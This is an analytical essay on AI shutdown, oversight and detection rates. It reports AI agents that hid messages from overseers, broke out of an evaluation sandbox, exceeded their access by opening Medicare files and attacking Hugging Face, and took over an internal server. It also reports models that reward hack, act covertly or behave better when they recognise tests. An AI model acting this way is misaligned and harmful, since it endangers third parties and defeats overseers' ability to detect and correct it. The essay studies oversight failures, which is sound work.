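They prove that a shutdown instructable system gives the human an average benefit of at least zero. If continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise the system continues, which is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that this minimum isn't negative.

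The first case fails without vigilance. Suppose a conversation is worth +1 to half of the chatbot's users and −4 to the other half, and a shutdown is worth 0. If all the harmed users notice and stop the chatbot, the average benefit is +0.5. If only 60% of them notice, the average is −0.3, even though the chatbot stops whenever a user asks. In this example, the chatbot does more good than harm only if more than 75% of the harmed users notice.

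Under this definition, a shutdown instructable system must ensure that the human is vigilant, so it can't deceive the human or withhold information to avoid a shutdown. But whether a system is shutdown instructable also depends on the particular human. The same chatbot could qualify with an attentive user and not with a tired one, so a developer couldn't certify it from tests of the chatbot alone.

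Carey and Everitt also review methods that try to make a system indifferent to being stopped. One of them, causal indifference, gets the system to prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether the request comes. This method gives the system no incentive to inform the human properly, so in the tank example it improves the valve but not the sensor.

The authors accept that constant supervision may be impractical, and they also consider "shutdown aligned" systems, which decide when to shut down. Such a system needs less supervision, but it protects human control less well because it can manipulate and disobey people while still stopping when it should. Their algorithm produces shutdown instructable systems if any are possible, but it requires knowledge of what the human values. They concede that with this knowledge a developer could simply build a system that pursues those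 values.

#### Knowledge and power

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They argue that a person's oversight is effective only if the person has causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access means having enough knowledge of the situation to notice the risk and identify which action would reduce it. Self-control and fitting intentions affect whether the person pays attention and then acts. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars on an uneventful day may lose self-control because nobody can stay attentive for that long.

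The paper also lists 16 example factors that help or hinder oversight, from interface design to exhaustion, and marks which of the four conditions each affects. Five affect causal power and 14 affect epistemic access. The list is not exhaustive, so the counts aren't measurements, but they suggest that noticing a problem depends on many more things than the power to stop it does.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly treat oversight as monitoring plus intervention. They say that intervening requires the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to do so. Unlike the product formula, neither framework gives a numerical rule for combining the conditions. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave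 open how much is enough.

### When "off" is not a safe state

Carey and Everitt's third condition, caution, prevents an AI system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable, which it could do without disobeying anyone. Once a hospital or an electricity network depends on the system, shutting it down may do more harm than letting it continue. A vigilant human would then have no reason to ask for a shutdown, even if the stop worked perfectly.

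*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes shutdown as a kind of handoff. In a self-driving car or an aircraft, shutdown would be extremely unsafe if it meant only that the system stopped exerting control, so the paper suggests defining a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. This is close to the safe state in functional safety engineering, but it also requires somebody to be ready to take over. Handing a car back to one driver is simpler than handing air traffic control back to a team, whose members have to coordinate as they receive it.

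*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists further reasons why switching off an AI system may not be simple. AI systems might run energy grids or hold so much unwritten knowledge that replacing them is difficult, and events might move too fast for people to respond. It adds that people can deactivate individual AI systems but have no off-switch for AI development as a whole.

Dependence on an AI system usually grows after it is introduced, so the safe state can disappear even if the system doesn't change. A company might install an AI system to answer routine customer questions, dismiss the staff who used to answer them, and find a year later that shutting the system down would leave it with no customer service. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, calls for documentation of how to shut down the whole application and its individual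 functions. It also calls for evidence that somebody has checked which other components and business processes depend on them and prepared measures to compensate. An engineer would probably want to repeat that check at intervals, since those dependencies change.

Some effects also continue after the system stops. An agent may have sent payments, published text, or passed work to other agents. Carey and Everitt give the last of these as a case where switching the agent off directly is ineffective. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* mentions a powerful system that copies itself before the shutdown takes effect. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower process, in which an agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work. Stopping the agent would leave that standard in place. Their definition of keeping control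 therefore includes being able to reverse the system's changes as well as halt them.

The overseers can include all this in the last factor of the product. Suppose the stop command works 99.9% of the time but leads to a safe state in only 90% of those cases. The factor is then about 0.9, and with detection at 0.6, the share averted is back to about 0.54.

A stop can itself be a hazard if somebody uses it at the wrong moment. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would force technology companies to build kill switches into their systems. The Washington Examiner published an opinion piece opposing the idea, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The title overstates the case, but functional safety engineers do treat needless shutdowns as a possible hazard. A switch that can take down a widely used service needs protection against mistakes and misuse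 that doesn't slow a legitimate stop too much.

### What non-resistance is worth

People who accept all of this can still disagree about the value of a system that doesn't resist. One position is that non-resistance is worthless without detection, because when detection is zero the product is zero, however willingly the system stops. Willingness to stop may even do harm if it persuades people to deploy a system they can't monitor. Thorstad also argues that technical strategies for securing shutdown considerably reduce a model's performance. But detection is rarely exactly zero, and the argument about zero doesn't settle what non-resistance is worth when detection is 0.6. At that level, a developer might accept the loss of performance to raise the share averted by six percentage points.

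Others hold that non-resistance is necessary but that detection limits its value. This follows from the product, which is also zero if the stop never works. Carey and Everitt's result supports this view, because their guarantee requires obedience and caution as well as vigilance. Improving the stop alone does not raise the limit set by detection. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires that a system have no incentive to prevent its shutdown and that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands. It identifies learning accurate proxies as the main remaining challenge. The risk then lies in the coverage of the training data and the quality of evaluation.

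Calling an AI system's non-resistance "necessary" is too strong when people can stop the system from outside. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, targets the resources AI agents need to run. If an agent can't get those resources elsewhere, its overseers can stop it without its cooperation. Non-resistance becomes necessary when a system can defeat such measures, but nobody can fully test such a system for it without taking the risk that the test is meant to rule out.

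The third position is that non-resistance has some value even when overseers detect nothing, because they can stop a system for other reasons. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance allows this, since a human who asks for shutdown more often than necessary, or even always, still counts as vigilant. A human with less information has to ask more often to remain vigilant.

Scheduled rollback is the clearest case. Suppose overseers return an agent to a clean copy once a week, and misbehaviour starts at a random moment and takes a day to cause harm. The next rollback then comes in time in one episode out of seven. With detection at 0.6 and a stop that works 90% of the time, this raises the share of harmful episodes averted from 0.54 to 0.59. Without detection, the share would still be 0.13. Rollback helps against faults that an agent acquires while running, such as a malicious instruction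 in its memory, but not against behaviour that training built into the clean copy. Similarly, restarting the Boeing 787's control units cleared the counter without removing the design fault.

Stops on suspicion depend on a weak form of detection, so they don't really contradict the second position. But non-resistance makes stops easier, so overseers can act on weaker evidence. Suppose one session in 1,000 is dangerous, and a vague warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous sessions and 5% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, overseers who stop at every warning catch 900 dangerous sessions and interrupt 49,950 harmless ones, so about one stop in 56 is justified. This policy is good only if a dangerous session does more than about 56 times as much harm as a stop. If the system resisted each stop, or if each stop shut down a service that people needed, overseers would have to wait for clearer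 signs and would catch fewer dangerous sessions. Non-resistance and a safe state can therefore both raise detection, which the simple product treats as fixed.

Overseers may also find and correct a problem long after it started. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study performance across many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. If a flaw does the same harm every week and developers find and fix it after ten weeks, they prevent 42 of the year's 52 harms, or 81%, without intervening in any individual case. This works only if the system does not block retraining.

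The choice between the three positions therefore depends partly on the kind of harm. The third position is persuasive for harm that recurs, because late detection still prevents most of it, so the power to correct the system has considerable value even with poor monitoring. If the harm is a single irreversible event, discovering it ten weeks later is too late to prevent it. The chance of detecting the problem in time then limits the value of non-resistance, except in the few episodes that a scheduled or precautionary stop interrupts.

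## How often, and how fast, faults in AI systems are detected

If overseers notice a fault too late, they cannot prevent the harm, even with a reliable shutdown mechanism and an AI system willing to be stopped. A law or standard could therefore set a minimum detection rate for faults or a maximum time to notice them, as IEC 61508 limits how often an automatic shutdown may fail.

### What the rules require

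The main binding law is the EU's AI Act. Its Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues analysed the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. Providers have to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor it, so that they can detect and address anomalies;
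- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first ability corresponds to the tank's sensor and the last to its valve. Sterz and colleagues call the Act's requirement to understand the system's limits vague, but its stop button highly concrete. The Act's list contains no detection rate or time limit. European standards bodies are meant to fill in the details, but a court could still find that a provider who followed their standards had not made oversight effective.

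People who watch a reliable system find it reasonable to turn their attention to other tasks, and after a long run without trouble they may stop checking. This problem gets worse as systems improve. A detection rate measured in an overseer's first week could therefore be too high a year later. Sterz and colleagues report that critics want evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. Chemical plants already work roughly that way, since an operator counts as a safeguard only after training and drills.

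These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* lists their uses, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control.
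- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products such as lifts and toys.

The amendment also exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission can instead add rules for AI under the machinery regulation, which already requires autonomous mobile machines to alert their remote supervisors to danger.

#### Standards and guidance

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) gives two conditions under which a controller, usually a person, can control an AI system. The system has to show its state to the controller, and it has to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The specification also covers how control passes from one controller to another, including the time and other resources this takes.

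Its definitions are stricter than the two conditions suggest. A state is safe only if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and uncertain states count as unsafe. This is hard to satisfy with deep learning, because developers can't list all of a model's outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The document also notes that a system can operate as specified while in an unsafe state. A monitor that only compared the system's behaviour with its specification would miss this.

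The definition of controllability has no numerical threshold. A system that clearly showed its state could meet both conditions even if its controller wasn't paying attention, because the conditions describe only the system.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, comes closest to the practice of safety engineers. If an application has a high protection requirement, its stop function must:

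- take priority over all its other functions;
- shut down all threats from the parts that the application controls;
- give people a way to control the threats that the application causes;
- remain active until somebody resets it;
- reset only after explicit confirmation.

The catalogue adapted these properties from a standard for industrial robots. Like the rules for emergency stops on machines, they make a stop dependable once somebody has called for it. The catalogue also requires developers to define a detection metric, an upper limit on detection failures, and a maximum response time for each kind of fault that the surrounding software should intercept. Developers should quantify these where possible. They must then trigger the detection mechanisms deliberately and check that the application reaches its fail-safe state, so the test covers both detection and response.

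The catalogue lets developers choose the numbers, but they have to justify them by the risk. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car need different rates, so a fixed rate for every application would make little sense. Developers could still choose a lenient figure, and an assessor would have to judge whether it was good enough.

The time available also depends on people's role. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that need a person's approval before each important action from systems that act alone while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. With approval, a person can notice a problem before it does any harm, but somebody has to check every request. A supervisor has less to check but must catch problems as they happen. They accept full automation, with built-in safeguards, for balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow.

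### Audits of models with planted flaws

The rules give no detection rate, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and ask people to find it, much as chip designers inject faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the automated scorers that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was.

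Three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. A hospital or regulator that uses a company's model over the internet usually has only the same access as the fourth team.

Three successes in four attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that such teams succeed at least 25% of the time. All four teams examined the same model, so the experiment tested one planted flaw and gives little idea of how well audits would find other flaws. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had reason to keep looking.

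In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the root cause in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42%. Automated audits are easy to repeat, but repetition has limits. Five independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success only about half the time, and somebody would still have to recognise the correct report.

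An audit takes place before release or between versions, so auditors have days or weeks to find a flaw that training introduced. An audit can't catch an agent that goes wrong during use because of the task it was given, so developers use monitors for that.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making its code pass the tests without solving the problem. A weaker model monitoring it caught 60% of the cheating from its actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

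The second monitor missed one-eighth as many cases as the first. If the same rates held for harmful episodes, every alarm came in time, and the stop worked 90% of the time, the share of harm averted would be 54% with the first monitor and about 86% with the second.

That is a large assumption, because the rates come from kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about and could label. The 95% therefore resembles a coverage figure for a listed set of faults. A monitor's specification also needs a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raised an alarm for every session would detect everything, but overseers would soon ignore it.

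The detection rate also depends on the monitored model. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, was less monitorable. Gaube and colleagues explain that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseers' ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Errors are harder to detect in a less readable model, even if the monitoring software and staff stay the same. In the 2025 experiment, the detection rate would have fallen to 60% if the reasoning had given the monitor no useful information, and the number of missed cases would have grown eightfold.

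### Models that recognise tests

Experiments with planted flaws and monitors assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell the two apart by asking them to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use.

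Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

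A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, in 26 evaluations. Training against such actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that part of the reasoning, the rate of covert actions was lower if the model believed it was in a test. Part of the measured improvement may therefore be due to the model's belief that it is being tested.

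A proof test that the equipment can recognise is weaker than it looks, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Testers then see misbehaviour in only p × (1 − r) of their tests. The usual 299 clean tests then show only that p × (1 − r), and not p itself, is below 1%:

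| Share of tests that the model recognises | Misbehaviour rate that 299 clean tests can't exclude |
|---|---|
| None | up to 1% |
| 50% | up to 2% |
| 80% | up to 5% |
| 95% | up to 20% |
| 99% | any rate |

Additional tests restore some of the lost confidence if r is moderate. With r at 80%, testers need about 1,500 clean tests to support the original claim, but they don't know r. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, though a real model might misbehave in some of them. More realistic tests would lower r, and so would reviewing samples of real use.

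### Four episodes at OpenAI

Incidents provide evidence that tests do not, because incidents are not staged. Four incidents in 2026 involved agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running.

| What happened | Date of event | Date OpenAI noticed | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet against the rules | 12 to 26 May | About 26 May | 5 August, in a conference talk |
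| An agent opened Medicare files | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Agents took control of an internal software server | 26 June to 4 July | 27 June (first alert), 5 July (extent) | 5 August, in the same talk |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | 11 to 13 July | 19 July (suspicious activity), 20 July (link to the attack) | 21 July, to the public |

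The dates for the three episodes other than Medicare come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the conference talk from its video.

The time from event to first notice ranges from one day for the software server to between 44 and 74 days for the Medicare files. The four cases can't give a detection rate, because the table omits episodes that nobody has noticed. The delays are also probably shorter than is typical, since an episode that takes a year to find would not yet be in the table.

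#### The alert of 27 June

In late June, OpenAI ran evaluations to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. A monitoring tool raised an alert one day after agents took control of the software server. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation run and saw that the agents were using the server to communicate and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

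Here the overseers had noticed in time to end the run, so the failure was in the decision. Activity that would be alarming elsewhere could have looked normal during a test of hacking skills, which may explain the advice and makes the alert resemble a nuisance alarm.

Eight days later the volume of activity had made the server unavailable and set off another alert. This time responders found evidence that somebody had gained administrator access. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

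The stop had set testing back by about two days. An evaluation run has no customers, so "off" was close to a safe state, and stopping on weak evidence would have done little harm.

It is less clear that a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out used a different weakness from the one OpenAI had repaired. But the July repair fixed only the server and did not address the agents' behaviour. An internal team had seen the agents' messages around 26 May, and responders saw them again on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the existence and significance of the messages were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The agents found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed.

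The Buncefield supervisors had dealt with their sticking gauge in much the same way. Repairing the server corrected the equipment, but OpenAI's leaders did not yet know that anything in the agents needed correcting.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them solve their evaluation tasks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions and dated the first one it could recover to 9 July. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

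Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the agents before OpenAI did, although OpenAI was running them and could have switched them off. Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems but could not switch them off, and it did not know who was running them. In the talk that Willison summarised, OpenAI said that the agents continued to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

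On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked the company whether the breach affected OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Willison believes that reply was when OpenAI realized the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI began containment the same day.

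A tank's designers would compare these delays with the process safety time. Once the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, they gained control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity about eight days after the intrusion, a delay roughly 15 times as long as the agents had needed. Its first containment measures then took less than a day, but the outcome at Hugging Face would have been the same if they had been instantaneous.

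In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, but OpenAI attributes the delay to late recognition, not to resistance to being stopped.

OpenAI ran the evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products, such as filters, instructions and automatic reviews, that might have detected the problem sooner. It had a good reason, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities and a test with the filters on would have measured the filters as well. But this also meant that the models had the least monitoring when they were most dangerous. The EU's machinery rules require an emergency stop to work in every operating mode, and evaluation is one of an AI system's operating modes.

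#### The Medicare files

In the Medicare case, any harm from opening the files was done the day they were opened, and stopping the system in August could not reverse it. It was still possible to tell the people affected and correct the system. OpenAI told the Australian government 12 weeks after the files were opened, and between 10 and 40 days after it learned of the access.

Late detection was still useful because it let OpenAI look for similar behaviour in its other agents, but the stop did not help the owners of the files.

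### What the developer's report gives credit for

OpenAI's technical report also sets out the four safeguards the company intends to rely on: security and containment, monitoring, alignment of the models, and incident response. The report states that security controls must be robust and independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. A tank's trip is kept separate from its gauge on the same principle. Before July, many research workloads shared a single set of credentials for the internal server, so one weakness affected all of them.

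According to the report, the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is plausible given how much the agents did, but it is weak evidence of coverage. Detecting one incident out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 5%. The incident contained thousands of actions, but they came from related agents with related aims, so they don't count as thousands of independent trials. The guardrails also provide no coverage in evaluations that run without them, however well they work in products.

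The plan expands the monitoring of models' written reasoning, which is probably the best single improvement on the list. The 2025 experiment suggests that this can catch far more than monitoring actions alone. However, it also loses the most effectiveness if newer models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring actions and network traffic would still work in that case, and measuring the two kinds of monitor separately would show how much protection remained.

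OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response. Judging by May and June, this may matter as much as better monitoring, because people inside the company had already noticed parts of the problem twice. A central team could connect a message seen in May with an alert in June. It would also need the authority to stop a run and a rule for when to do so. Otherwise, whoever received a better alarm might again advise that a stop wasn't required.

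OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outside checks of this are harder to find. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages therefore cover what the agents did, but not the alert that staff dismissed on 27 June or OpenAI's discovery of the attack on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

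The Fraunhofer catalogue would have required a developer to write down a limit on missed detections and a maximum response time before starting. For the July evaluations, a response time based on the speed of the attack would have been well under 13 hours, including the time to decide. The rule for operators in chemical plants would halve that time. A company that can't meet such a limit with people on call has to let the monitor stop the run automatically and accept that it will sometimes interrupt a harmless test.
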